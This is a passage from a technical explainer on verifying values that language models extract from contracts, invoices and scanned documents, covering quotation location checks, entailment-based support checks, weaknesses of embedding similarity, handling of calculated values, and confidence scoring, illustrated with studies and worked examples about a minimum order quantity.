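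In one case from the same study, the missing words matter. A document listed two hearing dates in a row, February 2 and July 24, 2012, after a French label. The model's copy kept the label and the July date but left out the February one. All 35 characters of the copy match, but the omission stretches the alignment to 52 characters, so the score is $35/52 = 0.67$, still above the cut-off. The copy shows only one date, so a reviewer needs the document's text to see that there are two and ask which one belongs in the field.

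The aligned text may still be too short to show whether it supports the extracted value. Barrow and colleagues prompt the model for the value plus one or two neighbouring words, which makes copying easier but removes context. "100 units" could come from a minimum order quantity, a discount or a shipment limit. Since the alignment gives the position, software can widen the passage to the full clause before the support check runs. Barrow and colleagues' best support check used the short aligned passages and caught about 85% of unsupported extractions.

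### Letting software copy the value

Once a program has the right passage, it can also read the value from it. The model marks where the MOQ is, and ordinary code reads the characters "150" and turns them into a number, so the model cannot write 150 beside a passage that contains 100.

Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) describes a system that divides the work this way to summarise the logs that industrial crews keep during a shift. In the first version, a language model read the log and wrote the whole summary as JSON. Every summary was valid JSON, but none had content in every required section.

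The engineers then checked which fields had values that already existed in the log. More than half did, including timestamps, severity levels and the crew's own descriptions. Code now copies those fields, while the model makes the judgements, such as which section an entry belongs in. The model attaches each answer to the entry's identifier, so the code can join it to the original record. If the model returns a different value for a copied field, the code keeps the original and logs the difference.

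In Microsoft's tests on 15 synthetic logs, every copied field matched its source, as the design guarantees. The share of summaries containing all the required sections rose from 0% to 100% after several rounds of repairs, but this figure doesn't measure whether the model's judgements were right.

Contracts are harder because their values do not come in labelled records. The model still has to choose the passage, and if it chooses the price list instead of the MOQ clause, code will copy 150 from the price list. Code can copy "six weeks" and convert it to planning periods, but it cannot copy a category such as "virtual hearing" if those words never appear. The model has to write that kind of value, and only a support check can test it.

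As a compromise, the model can write the value as usual while code independently reads the number in the span. If the two differ, the gate withholds the field. This catches miscopied numbers without requiring the model to mark exact characters, but a span with several numbers needs a rule for choosing among them.

Copying from a position also requires every program to count in the same units. The Elixir version of LangExtract counts bytes, and an accented letter such as "é" takes two bytes. In the guide's example, "au lait" begins at byte 6 of "café au lait", but a program that counts characters and starts at character 6 returns "u lait". The same error could turn "150 units" into "50 units" in a contract with one accented letter before the MOQ clause.

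### Finding evidence on scanned pages

A scan is an image, so a program cannot search it for a quotation until optical character recognition (OCR) turns it into text. Anthropic's citations feature cannot cite a scan that has no extractable text. A developer can run OCR first, but the location check then compares the quotation with the OCR output rather than the page. If the software misreads 150 as 160, a quotation of "160 units" will pass.

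An ordinary PDF can contain text that differs from what a reader sees. In one of Anthropic's examples, the cited text has an invisible control character in the middle of "self-improvement". If a model copied the word correctly, an exact search for it would fail.

The alternative is to locate the evidence in the image. In *VERDICT*, P M, Vignesh and colleagues (2026) start with values that a separate model, Gemini 3 Flash, has already extracted. A smaller model, the *locator*, receives the page image and all the values, and returns box coordinates for each value, or null if it cannot find the value. They trained the locator on 10,500 documents and compared it with text matching, which runs OCR, searches for each value and uses the layout to choose when there are several matches. The table gives the percentage of fields for which each method found the right region.

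| Documents | Text matching | Locator before training | Locator after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business documents like those in training | 56.5 | 42.1 | 85.2 |
| Shareholder notices | 68.6 | 1.9 | 58.6 |
| Foreign-agent registrations | 66.5 | 42.1 | 69.9 |

Training made the locator far better than text matching on documents like those it was trained on, but the advantage mostly disappeared on the other two types. Text matching did better on the shareholder notices, printed forms where values appear exactly as the extractor returns them. The untrained locator found about one field in 50 on those notices, so a small general-purpose model is not a reliable source of coordinates without training.

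Text matching fails when the extractor reformats a value. If a page has "1.250,00" and the extractor returns 1250.00, a simple search finds nothing. On the familiar documents, P M and colleagues found no match for 7.5% of fields. In one currency column, 688 of 1,263 fields had no match, so a gate that required one would have withheld more than half of the column, including correct values. Barrow and colleagues address this by prompting for the original string as well as the standardised value, so that software can search for the original.

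Wrong matches were a bigger problem than missing ones. Text matching returned a region for 92.5% of the familiar fields, but it was the right region for only 56.5%, so 36% got a wrong one. Some of these errors came from the extractor, whose values agreed with the reference answers only 60% of the time. Still, a gate that checks only whether the value appears somewhere on the page would accept all of that 36%.

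P M and colleagues therefore add another check after the locator draws its box. Software runs OCR, compares the words inside the box with the value, and counts how many places in the document contain the same value. The results contribute to a confidence score for the evidence, which is separate from the score for the value because a correct value can come with the wrong box.

They also tested a version with no locator, which scored the regions found by text matching. On familiar documents, 61% of fields passed when evidence needed a score of at least 0.5, and 81% of those had the right region. With the trained locator, 92% passed, and 90% of those had the right region. Text matching did better on the shareholder notices, where 79% of accepted fields had the right region, compared with 68% for the locator, at almost the same acceptance rate. A company that processes one fixed form may therefore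 not need a locator.

Hallucinated values were too rare in the study's data to examine, so the results mostly measure how well each method locates values that are on the page. They do not measure how often the locator would return null for a hallucinated payment term of 30 days rather than draw a box around some other 30.

### Tables, split evidence and lists

Evidence for a number in a table, such as the addendum's price list, needs the cell, its row label and its column heading, which text extraction may leave many lines apart. Anthropic's citations feature lets the developer supply blocks of text instead of having software split the document into sentences. The developer can make each table row a block and repeat the column headings in it, which keeps the number with its labels.

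Some values depend on several passages. The addendum's reduced MOQ, for example, depends on both the clause that sets the minimum and the one that lowers it. A model asked for a single quotation may join the two. LangExtract's second matching rule would then keep only the opening fragment and lose the reduction. In SafePassage, any text between the clauses would lengthen the alignment and lower its score. A schema should instead accept a list of quotations, and the gate should search for each one separately and require all to pass.

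A calculated value may not appear anywhere in the document. For example, a contract may give a monthly fee and a term of 12 months without stating the total. The fee and the term should then be separate fields, each with its own quotation, and code should multiply them.

When a model extracts a list, it may use one quotation to support many items. Ma and colleagues' automated checks flagged three entries that contained several items and relied on overly broad excerpts. If a model returns five price tiers and quotes the entire price list, the quotation passes the location check even if the document has only four tiers. Each item needs its own passage, as in SafePassage, where the model returns every item as a separate object with its own evidence.

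A model can use the same passage twice even when it gives a separate quotation for each item. LangExtract first tries to match repeated items to successive places in the text, so the second mention of a name maps to its second appearance. But if the model returns an item twice and the document contains it only once, the extra copy goes to a fresh search under the Elixir version's rules. That search finds the first appearance again and labels it an exact match, so the gate has to compare the positions and withhold the duplicate.

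## How is it decided that the quotation supports the value?

The support check has to reject "150–299 units" as evidence for a minimum order quantity (MOQ) of 150, although the location check accepts it. *VERDICT: Agreement Beats Pixel-Space Verification in Real-Document OCSR* (2026), a chemistry paper unrelated to the P M and colleagues system of the same name, gives an idea of how often this matters. Of 235 numbers extracted from articles, 216 appeared verbatim in the article, and another 15 appeared there but belonged in a different field. A search for the number alone would have accepted all 231.

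### Turning a field into a sentence

Support checks use a method from *natural language inference*, the task of deciding whether one text (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis). The premise can entail the hypothesis, contradict it, or do neither, in which case it is called neutral.

Barrow and colleagues use the document's own wording as the premise. They make the hypothesis by joining the field's name to its value, as in "Hearing Date: 2012-01-17". An *entailment model*, a small network trained on pairs of texts, gives a probability for each of the three relations, and the probability of entailment is the support score. For the hypothesis "MOQ: 150 units", the correct labels would be:

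| Passage | Label |
|---|---|
| "the MOQ per PO line is 150 units" | entailment |
| "150–299 units" | neutral |
| "minimum order quantity is 100 units" | contradiction |

The gate withholds the value if the quotation is labelled as contradicting it or as neutral. The label still helps a reviewer, because a contradiction means the contract has a different value, while a neutral label may just mean that the wrong passage was quoted.

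A true value can also fail if the quotation doesn't support it. In one of Barrow and colleagues' examples, a model returned "Canada" as a location and quoted "refugee protection division". The case was Canadian, but the quoted words don't show that. Another model classified a hearing as private and quoted only "date(s) of hearing".

The check covers only what the hypothesis mentions. "MOQ: 150 units" doesn't name the part, the site or the period, so a clause about a different part, site or period can entail it. A developer can write a fuller hypothesis, such as "the minimum order for this part, delivered to this site in June 2025, is 150 units", but the quotation must then be longer, because it has to include the heading or definition that names the part and site.

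### Choosing a checker

A general entailment model, used as released, takes the fewest resources. Another option is to use a language model as a judge. Barrow and colleagues' judge receives the field and the passage, writes out its reasoning and returns a verdict. In one of the worked examples in its prompt, the extracted field is "Judge: Joe Burrow" and the passage is "the claimant joe burrow", so the correct verdict is that the passage does not support the field. A developer can also *fine-tune* a small entailment model, which means training it further on labelled examples from the task.

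Barrow and colleagues compared these options on extractions their nine models made from Canadian refugee cases. People labelled 1,500 of the extractions, and up to 500 of those were used as training examples. In the table, recall is the share of unsupported extractions that the checker flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct.

| Checker | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
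| General entailment model (DeBERTaV3) | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| General hallucination detector (HHEM 2.1) | 0.24 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Entailment model tuned on GPT-4.1's labels | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| Entailment model tuned on human labels | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| Entailment model tuned on both | 0.86 | 0.93 |

The general entailment model missed about four in five unsupported values, and two-thirds of its flags were wrong. This is probably because it was trained on ordinary sentences, while these pairs consist of a field label and a few words from a legal form.

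Tuning fixed most of this with little human work. Annotators labelled 500 extractions in about two hours, and GPT-4.1 labelled roughly 40,000 more. When the small model was first tuned on GPT-4.1's labels, 200 human labels were enough for it to beat GPT-4.1 on a score that combines precision and recall.

Checking 1,000 fields costs about $2 with GPT-4.1 and less than a tenth of a cent with the small tuned model. *Small Encoders Can Rival Large Decoders in Detecting Groundedness* (2025) reports that tuned small models matched the best language models at up to 1,000 times lower cost. One bad order under a supply contract costs far more than $2, so the saving matters mainly to companies that process millions of invoices. GPT-4.1 is an old model by now, and a current judge might outperform the tuned one.

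The tuned model has a narrower range because its training and test examples covered the same few fields. A company that wanted to check minimum order quantities would need to label some examples of them. P M and colleagues found a similar loss with their score, which rates whether the evidence came from the right place on the page. The chance that a correct location scored higher than a wrong one was 0.906 on familiar documents but 0.641 and 0.675 on two new sets, where 0.5 is guessing. About 120 labelled fields from each new set raised those figures to 0.905 and 0.829.

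A second comparison also favours language models over an untuned entailment model, though it exaggerates the gap. Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar (2026), in *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs*, tested 2,035 scientific and clinical claims, giving every checker the same five sentences for each claim. The entailment model scored 0.32 and three small language models scored 0.64 to 0.79, on a scale from 0 to 1 that weights the three labels equally.

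The entailment model processed each sentence separately, so it could not combine evidence. The rule for merging its five results also ignored the neutral probabilities and compared only entailment with contradiction. With a threshold of 0.52, the rule could return "not enough evidence" only when entailment and contradiction each had a share between 48% and 52%. That was the correct label for half of the claims, so a poor score was nearly certain. A gate avoids this problem if it uses the probability of entailment directly.

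Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues also tried combining the checkers. The system kept a verdict only if the entailment model and the language model agreed, and otherwise returned "not enough evidence". Scores fell for all three language models, to between 0.60 and 0.74, because the weaker checker often overturned correct verdicts. Requiring agreement makes a gate stricter, which is worthwhile only if the added checker doesn't reject too many good values.

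### Fifty unsupported values in a thousand

The best extractor in Barrow and colleagues' study, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave adequate evidence for 95% of its values. In 1,000 values from such an extractor, about 50 would lack adequate evidence. The best tuned checker, with a recall of 0.857, would catch 43 of them and miss 7. GPT-4.1 would miss 11, and the general entailment model about 40.

It is harder to predict how many good values the gate would withhold, because the checker's precision depends on how many unsupported values there are to find. A precision of 0.93 suggests about three false alarms for 43 correct flags, but an extractor that makes fewer errors would leave the checker fewer unsupported values to catch and slightly more good values to flag wrongly.

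Let $b$ be the share of unsupported values in the labelled set, $R$ the recall and $P$ the precision there. The share of good values that the checker wrongly flags is then

$$F = \frac{R(1-P)}{P} \cdot \frac{b}{1-b}.$$

The labelled set pools all nine extractors, and the other eight did worse than o4-mini, so $b$ was probably above 5%. The next table shows the formula's results for several possible values of $b$, assuming that $F$ and $R$ stay the same for the new extractor.

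| Unsupported share in the labelled set | False alarms among 950 good values | Precision with the new extractor |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 | 93% |
| 10% | 7 | 86% |
| 20% | 16 | 73% |
| 30% | 27 | 61% |

If the labelled set had 30% unsupported values, nearly four in ten flags in the new setting would be false alarms, even with the same checker. A company should therefore measure precision on its own documents, with its own extractor, before deciding how many reviewers it needs.

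Barrow and colleagues state in their summary that their method "reduces hallucinations by up to 85%". That figure is the method's recall of 0.857 on labelled extractions, not a before-and-after comparison of a system in use. Catching those 43 errors shows a real reduction only if the gate withholds every flagged value and new errors resemble the labelled ones. A stronger extractor may make subtler errors, which would lower recall. The figure also excludes omissions.

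### Checkers that overlook a changed number

Even a checker with good overall scores can miss the kind of error that matters most for an MOQ. In *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, Aarnes and Setty (2026) took true claims from a fact-checking dataset and changed the numbers but not the evidence. The table shows the percentage of unaltered claims each checker accepted, then the percentages of altered claims it rejected.

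| Checker | True claims accepted | Random new number rejected | New number written in words rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 78.1 | 90.1 | 86.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.7 | 92.1 | 86.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, untuned | 86.4 | 87.0 | 69.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, tuned on unaltered claims | 95.8 | 12.5 | 7.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, tuned on both kinds | 93.2 | 99.5 | 96.3 |

The fourth row shows the risk of tuning a checker on ordinary claims. The tuned model had the best score on unaltered true claims but lost nearly all its ability to detect wrong numbers. Adding altered numbers to the training data restored that ability. Barrow and colleagues' labels came from the extractors' natural output, which may contain few errors of this kind, so their tuned checker could have the same weakness.

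The repair takes almost no work for extracted fields, because a program can copy a supported example, change 150 to 100 in the value and label the result unsupported without an annotator. The language models would probably do better on an MOQ than in this test, where the evidence was longer and messier than a contract clause.

Ordinary code can also catch a changed number, just as it can catch a miscopied quotation. *VERITYGATE* (2026), a design for checking written summaries of financial data, requires every number to match the source exactly and restricts the type of evidence each claim can cite. For example, a claim that a fee is worth paying must cite the break-even calculation for that fee. A contract system could similarly require the evidence for an MOQ to come from a clause labelled "minimum order". That would exclude the price list if the labels are right.

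### Extracting again from the quotation alone

An entailment checker receives the proposed value along with the passage, whereas a *sufficiency test* gives the language model only the quotation, asks for the field again and compares the two answers. If the model answers 150 again from "the MOQ per PO line is 150 units", the quotation is sufficient. Given only "150–299 units", the model should answer "not stated".

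In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026) used this test to examine how well models identify their own evidence. They asked three older models to list the numbers of the sentences behind each answer, so every passage came from the source text. They then repeated the question with only those sentences. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the answer stayed the same.

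| Model | Average over five datasets | Contracts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 65 | 59 |
| GPT-4o | 74 | 71 |
| Gemini 2 Flash | 53 | 55 |

All of these passages would pass a location check, yet between a quarter and a half failed the sufficiency test. An answer can still be right when its passage fails, because the model may have cited the right clause but left out a heading or definition that the clause depends on. Newer models would presumably do better. The rates also may not carry over to numeric answers, since most of the contract questions had yes-or-no answers.

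When the model's own quotation fails, a program can search for a better one. Lin and colleagues built a system called BLIP that does this without access to the model's internals:

1. Divide the document into 20 blocks and rank them by how relevant they seem to the question and answer.
2. Give the model the top block, then the top two, and so on, until the original answer returns. If about eight blocks are not enough, switch to a binary search over the ranked blocks.
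3. Remove sentences from the result, starting at the end, and keep each removal if the answer still returns. In longer passages, try removing one sentence, then two, then four, and go back to one after a failure.
4. Repeat the third step until no single sentence can go without changing the answer.

The search is designed so that the final passage always reproduces the answer. For contracts, this passage averaged 2.8% of the document, or about 280 of 10,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). The search took about ten seconds and cost 1.4 times as much as answering the question from the full contract. By comparison, removing one sentence at a time from a full scientific paper took more than two hours and cost over 100 times as much as answering the original question.

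The search is repeated for each field, so running it on all 26 fields of the schema in *A Few Good Clauses* would take about as much compute as asking 36 questions over the full contract. It takes less compute to test the model's own quotation first, with one short call per field, and search only when that test fails.

Lin and colleagues also asked eight people to rate the evidence for answers about four documents. On average, they rated the usefulness of BLIP's passages 4.75 out of 5, compared with 3.1 for passages chosen by a similarity search. The study was small, but it suggests that short, sufficient passages are also easier for a reviewer to use.

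Reproducing an answer does not justify it. If the model misread the full document, it can misread the quotation in the same way. A passage can also produce the right value by accident. In an example from Lin and colleagues, the question is when a paper was published, and the passage is a reference-list entry for a different paper from the same year. For an MOQ, the schema must allow "not stated" during the test. Otherwise, the model may have to return a number and pick 150 from the price list again.

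The shortest passage that reproduces an answer can leave out text a reviewer needs. When a model is asked for the average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, it returns 3, and the single number 3 is then a minimal passage that reproduces the answer. Similarly, the addendum's first clause is enough to reproduce an MOQ of 150, so BLIP would remove the second clause, which lowers the MOQ to 100 after 600 units. A reviewer who read only the minimal passage would miss this exception, so the review screen should also show the surrounding clauses.

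### Why similar wording is weak evidence

Some systems measure similarity instead of checking support. An *embedding model* turns a text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts about similar things get vectors that point in similar directions. The *cosine similarity* of two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction and decreases as their directions diverge.

Adeseye, Isoaho and Adeseye (2026), in *Parallel LLM Reasoning for Bias-Resilient, Robust Conceptual Abstraction*, use it in PECII, a system that extracts themes from interviews. PECII accepts a claim $h$ with a quotation $q$ if the quotation has a valid position in the source, is long enough, and satisfies

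$$\cos(\mathrm{emb}(h), \mathrm{emb}(q)) \ge \tau,$$

where $\mathrm{emb}$ is the embedding and $\tau$ a threshold. A further checker can review difficult cases, but it is optional.

Adeseye and colleagues report that unsupported claims fell from 34% to 3% with the smallest model they tested and from 9% to 2% with ChatGPT 5.2. They count a claim as supported if it has a valid position and a cosine similarity above 0.75. This is almost the same test the filter applies, so the measured rate would fall even if similarity had little to do with support. They also tested on 82 interviews about privacy in workplace surveys, and similarity of topic is more useful for checking a theme than a number.

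The hypothesis "the minimum order quantity is 150 units" and the quotation "the minimum order quantity is 100 units" have the same topic and differ only in the number, so their similarity will be high even though the quotation contradicts the hypothesis.

In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested 13 embedding models on sentences that differed only in a number. For example, a model should place "Investor Alice owns a 20% stake" closer to the question "Who owns over 15% of the company?" than the same sentence with 5%. The models were correct 54% of the time on average, when guessing would give 50%. For three-digit whole numbers, like the MOQ, the average was 50.6%.

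Newer embedding models haven't solved the problem. Opitz and Michail (2026), in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, had 24 models compare physical quantities and found that similarity followed spelling more than amount. Two popular models placed 2.5 metres closer to 7.5 metres than to 3 metres. Similarity scores were also unreliable for equal amounts in different units, so they cannot confirm that 1 kilometre equals 1,000 metres.

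Raising the similarity threshold doesn't help, because a threshold strict enough to reject a reversal of meaning can also reject a harmless edit. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares a sentence about available funding with two edited versions. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" gave a similarity of 0.96, while negating the sentence gave 0.98.

Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, found that embedding-based detectors caught 94% of artificial hallucinations with no false alarms. But on three benchmarks of real model output, they wrongly flagged 50%, 88% and 100% of the good answers.

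Similarity is still useful for finding candidate passages because it takes little compute. BLIP uses it to rank blocks, then tests whether the chosen text reproduces the answer. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, the most similar 10% of a contract, selected by similarity alone, reproduced the answer only 62% of the time.

### Converted and calculated values

When a value has been converted or calculated, the record needs the calculation as well as the quotation. For example, the addendum gives a lead time of "six weeks", but the optimiser may need the figure in days. An exact comparison of numbers would reject "Lead time: 42 days", and an entailment model would have to do arithmetic to accept it.

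Suppose an invoice is dated May 14, 2025, and payable within 30 days. The system should store both quotations, the inputs taken from them, the rule "date plus 30 calendar days" and the result, June 13. The support check tests each quotation against its own input, and code repeats the calculation. In general, for a value $v$ calculated from inputs $v_1, \dots, v_k$ by a rule $g$, the gate requires

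$$e_i \text{ entails } v_i \text{ for every } i, \qquad \text{and} \qquad g(v_1, \dots, v_k) = v,$$

where $e_i$ is the evidence span for input $v_i$.

Dates also need a recorded convention. The quotation "03/04/2025" supports March 4 under the United States convention and April 3 under the British one. The convention might come from the supplier's country or from another date in the document, such as one with a day above 12.

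The language model can propose the calculation without performing it. *Evidence First, Arithmetic Second* (2026) describes a system for answering questions about documents in which the model lists the quoted facts, units and assumptions and writes an arithmetic expression. Code then evaluates the expression and rejects any operation not on an approved list.

This removes arithmetic errors but not errors in choosing what to calculate. If the invoice allows 30 business days, adding 30 calendar days gives June 13 every time, but the payment is due on June 25 if no public holidays fall in between. *Evidence First, Arithmetic Second* gives the example of a model treating a promised payment as already made. The system has optional rules that flag such cases, but in the reported runs it was not required to withhold the flagged answers.

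Fixed formulas leave the model less choice in how it derives a value. *From Papers to Property Tables* (2026) describes a system that extracts the properties of materials, using a prompt that includes the physical laws. When an article doesn't report a material's bulk modulus (its resistance to compression), the model calculates it from other reported quantities and logs the equation and inputs. The log also distinguishes calculated values from those read in the text or taken from a graph.

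If the document states a total as well as its parts, the gate can check the total against their sum. *LAVA* (2026), a system for auditing financial documents, prompts the model to return the stated value and a formula such as "100 + 200 + 300", and tells it not to compute the result. Code can then calculate the sum. A mismatch may mean that the model chose the wrong inputs or that the document contains an error, so a person has to review it.

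A number's unit is often stated far from the number itself. *Beyond Top-K* (2026) includes a benchmark of 51 questions about a long financial document. Fifteen of them use pages that report amounts in crore (10 million), and another fifteen use pages that report amounts in lakh (100,000). The unit applies to the whole page, so quoting only the table cell doesn't show whether "12.5" means 125 million or 1.25 million. The evidence must also include the heading that gives the unit, and the record should include the conversion.

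The replay should be strict. *PANINI-DR* (2026), a research system that answers questions from many documents, repeats each recorded calculation from its inputs and compares the result with the answer. It doesn't allow conversions missing from the record or count an empty list as evidence. For a contract, the second rule would stop a system that found no fees from reporting total fees of zero. The audit covered only answers that had already earned credit, so it shows whether correct answers were traceable but doesn't measure how many wrong ones the replay would catch.

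After the first check, a system can rerun a stored calculation to see whether the value still matches its source. The software in *Value-level data provenance in an electronic laboratory notebook* (2026) keeps a source record for each value and replays the extraction or formula against the raw files. It flags a value if the source file is missing or no longer contains the input. If a person edits a value that the software had read from a file, the record changes to "manual" but still names the original source. A procurement system with similar records could recalculate the lead time when an addendum changes "six weeks" to "eight weeks", instead of continuing to plan with 42 days.

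## What does a confidence score add, and where should the threshold lie?

The location and support checks remove values that lack evidence, but some values that pass are still wrong. The best support check in Barrow and colleagues' study missed about one unsupported value in seven, and neither check would detect that a scanner had misread 150 as 160. A confidence score ranks the remaining values by how likely they are to be right, so a company can accept the highest-ranked ones and send the rest to its reviewers.

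### Three simple scores

At each step, a language model assigns a *token probability* to every possible next fragment of text, or token, and some providers return the probability of the token it chose. Most values span several tokens, so the developer has to reduce their probabilities to a single score. Suppose a model reads the part number 4719 from a faded scan, one digit per token, with probabilities of 0.99, 0.99, 0.55 and 0.99. The first token's probability, 0.99, and the mean, 0.88, both hide the doubt about the third digit. The lowest probability is 0.55 and the product is 0.53.

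*Self-stated confidence* is a number that the prompt asks the model to write next to the value. It works with any model, but the number is generated text, like the value.

*Agreement over repeated runs* is the share of runs that return the same value when the model extracts the field several times with some randomness. Five runs cost five times as much as one, and the score can only move in steps of 0.2. The score also misses any error that every run repeats.

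All three scores can be high for a wrong value. If the model wrongly takes a minimum order quantity (MOQ) of 150 from the price list, it may copy the digits with a probability near 1, state a confidence of 95 out of 100 and return 150 in all five runs.

### Ranking, calibration and the error curve

The usual measure of ranking is the *AUC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct field scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

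*Calibration* is a separate property. A score is calibrated if, among fields that score about 0.9, about 90% are right. To measure it, researchers sort $N$ fields into bins by score and average the gap between each bin's accuracy and its mean score:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

This is the *expected calibration error*. Scores can rank fields well but be poorly calibrated, or the reverse. Halving every score leaves the ranking unchanged but ruins the calibration. Giving every field the same score, equal to the overall accuracy, produces perfect calibration but no ranking.

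With some labelled fields, a developer can repair calibration by fitting a curve from scores to observed accuracy. It is harder to fix scores that do a poor job of ranking correct fields above incorrect ones. *Can You Trust the Confidence?* (2026), a benchmark with more than 70,000 field checks, found that calibration ranged from near-perfect to severely overconfident across seven models. It also found that this kind of correction rescaled the scores without improving the ranking.

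Simple confidence scores vary widely in how well they rank correct fields above wrong ones. *Confidence-Gated Extraction of Handwritten Bengali Land Records* (Munim, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for land registers in which most errors are misread digits. The lowest token probability in a field had an AUC of 0.92 to 0.97. On the register's index pages, the first token's probability had an AUC of only 0.60 for record numbers and 0.64 for lists of plots, because the misread digit was often not the first. The mean was far better than the first token on the land records, but *Can You Trust the Confidence?* reports that the first token beat the mean on its documents, so the right way to combine token probabilities depends on the fields.

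A model's stated confidence is usually a weaker signal than its token probabilities. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) reports an AUC of up to 0.99 for token probability, while the same models' stated confidence was no better than chance. Larger models may do better. *Can You Trust the Confidence?* found that the quality of the scores rose steadily with capability among Anthropic's Claude models.

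For a company, the most useful picture is the curve of error against acceptance rate. Sort the fields from the highest score to the lowest, accept them one at a time, and plot the error rate among the accepted fields. If $E_k$ of the top $k$ fields are wrong, the area under this curve is

$$\mathrm{AURC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{E_k}{k},$$

which is the average error rate over all possible cut-offs. Lower is better.

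### ExtractConf and its 267 test fields

Kumar, who works at the document-processing company Perfios, built a trained score called ExtractConf. It uses the two readings of each document described earlier, one that asks for each field and one that lists whatever the document contains. From these it calculates 40 signals:

- 14 describe the token probabilities in the two readings.
- 12 describe how well OCR software read the value and its label, and whether the value appears in the OCR text at all.
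- 2 measure whether the two readings agree on the value.
- 7 describe the places on the page where each reading found the value, including how far apart they are and how sharp the image is.
- 5 give the type of field, such as a date or a number.

A classifier made of many small decision trees learns from labelled fields to combine the signals into one score. Kumar used 1,339 fields that GPT-4o had extracted from real invoices, 1,072 for training and 267 for testing. GPT-4o got 26.6% of the test fields wrong.

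| Score | AUC | Area under the error curve | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean token probability | 0.705 | 0.145 | 0.245 |
| Self-stated confidence | 0.692 | 0.146 | 0.163 |
| Agreement over five runs | 0.744 | 0.138 | 0.075 |
| Trained on token signals only | 0.880 | 0.076 | 0.180 |
| Trained on OCR signals only | 0.896 | 0.079 | 0.197 |
| Trained on all but the second reading | 0.911 | 0.065 | 0.184 |
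| ExtractConf, all signals | 0.928 | 0.043 | 0.199 |
| ExtractConf, recalibrated | 0.928 | 0.042 | 0.048 |

Much of the improvement came from training rather than new information. With the token signals alone, performance rose from 0.705 to 0.880 once a classifier could use their lowest values and spread as well as their mean.

Kumar emphasises that OCR signals beat token signals and concludes that the document, not the model, causes most extraction errors. The evidence for this is thin. With 267 fields, each AUC has a standard error of about 0.02, which is larger than the 0.016 gap between the two kinds of signal, and the token signals have the slightly better error curve. A contract that arrives as digital text would have no OCR signals anyway.

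The reported accuracy of 99.1% when ExtractConf accepts the top 80% of fields is impossible on the test set. Only 196 of the 267 fields were correct, and the top 80% is about 214 fields, so the accuracy could not exceed $196/214 = 91.6\%$.

Kumar also attributes the 99.1% to "the top confidence band" without giving the band's size, but the percentage nearly determines it. One error in 106 to 117 fields rounds to 99.1%, while two errors would require at least 209 correct fields, more than the test set contains. The band therefore contained roughly 110 fields, about 40% of the test set, with one error. The exact 95% interval for the accuracy runs from about 95% to 99.98%, and it should be wider because errors tend to occur together in the same invoice.

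The area of 0.043 also looks too low. With 71 wrong fields out of 267, even a perfect ranking has an area of about 0.039. An AUC of 0.928 means that 7.2% of the $196 \times 71 = 13{,}916$ pairs of one correct and one wrong field, or about 1,000, are in the wrong order. Each adds at least $1/267^2$ to the area, so the total should be at least 0.053 under the usual definition. ExtractConf would still have the best curve in the table, but its claimed 70% reduction in area relative to mean token probability would shrink to 63% at most.

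Kumar then applied the classifier to 828 fields from shop receipts without retraining it. Much of the ranking carried over (AUC 0.858), but the calibration did not, with an error of 0.237. Recalibrating on labelled receipts cut the error to 0.025. Kumar suggests that about 165 labels are enough, but that is the size of each held-out fifth in the test, and each curve would normally have been fitted to the other four-fifths, about 660 fields.

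*Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a larger study from the Singapore bank OCBC, supports combining signals. It tested two models on three sets of business documents, with about 1,700 to 5,100 fields per model and set. Self-stated confidence and agreement over five runs had AUCs of 0.54 to 0.74. A trained score that added image quality, rules such as "net plus tax equals gross", and each field's usual position in similar past documents had AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99.

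In one example, a model returned a document's print date instead of its issue date, with a stated confidence of 0.995. The print date did appear legibly in the footer, but issue dates rarely appear there, so the trained score was 0.083.

The next table shows the percentage of fields that the full system could accept while keeping the error rate among accepted fields at or below a target. The full system also chose between the two models' answers when they disagreed.

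| Documents | 5% error | 10% error | 20% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real invoices | 28.1 | 49.4 | 66.5 |
| Synthetic invoices | 68.4 | 72.3 | 81.6 |
| Advertising orders | 41.3 | 70.8 | 83.8 |

Self-stated confidence and agreement let through at most 7.0% of fields at the 10% target.

### Why points do not add up to a probability

Some systems skip training and award points for each check that a value passes. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (Răduță, Velicu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a score in a design from the software company FlowX.AI. In its worked example, an amount earns 0.30 if it appears in the source, 0.40 if it appears beside the right label, 0.15 if its format is valid and 0.15 if it lies in a plausible range.

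Consider the MOQ of 150 copied from the words "150–299 units" in the price list. The number is in the document, it is a whole number and it is a plausible minimum, but it isn't beside an MOQ label. Its score is

$$0.30 + 0 + 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.60.$$

A minimum order quantity of 200 that appears nowhere in the contract still scores 0.30, because any realistic made-up number has a valid format and a plausible size.

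The 0.60 comes from weights the designers chose, and no labelled data connect those weights to how often values are correct, so it does not mean the value has a 60% chance of being right. A correct MOQ would also score 0.60 if it were in a table with its label in a distant column heading. The share of values with that score that are right might vary from nearly all to almost none, depending on the company's contracts. To turn the score into a probability, a developer would have to label a sample of fields as right or wrong and record the share that is right at each score.

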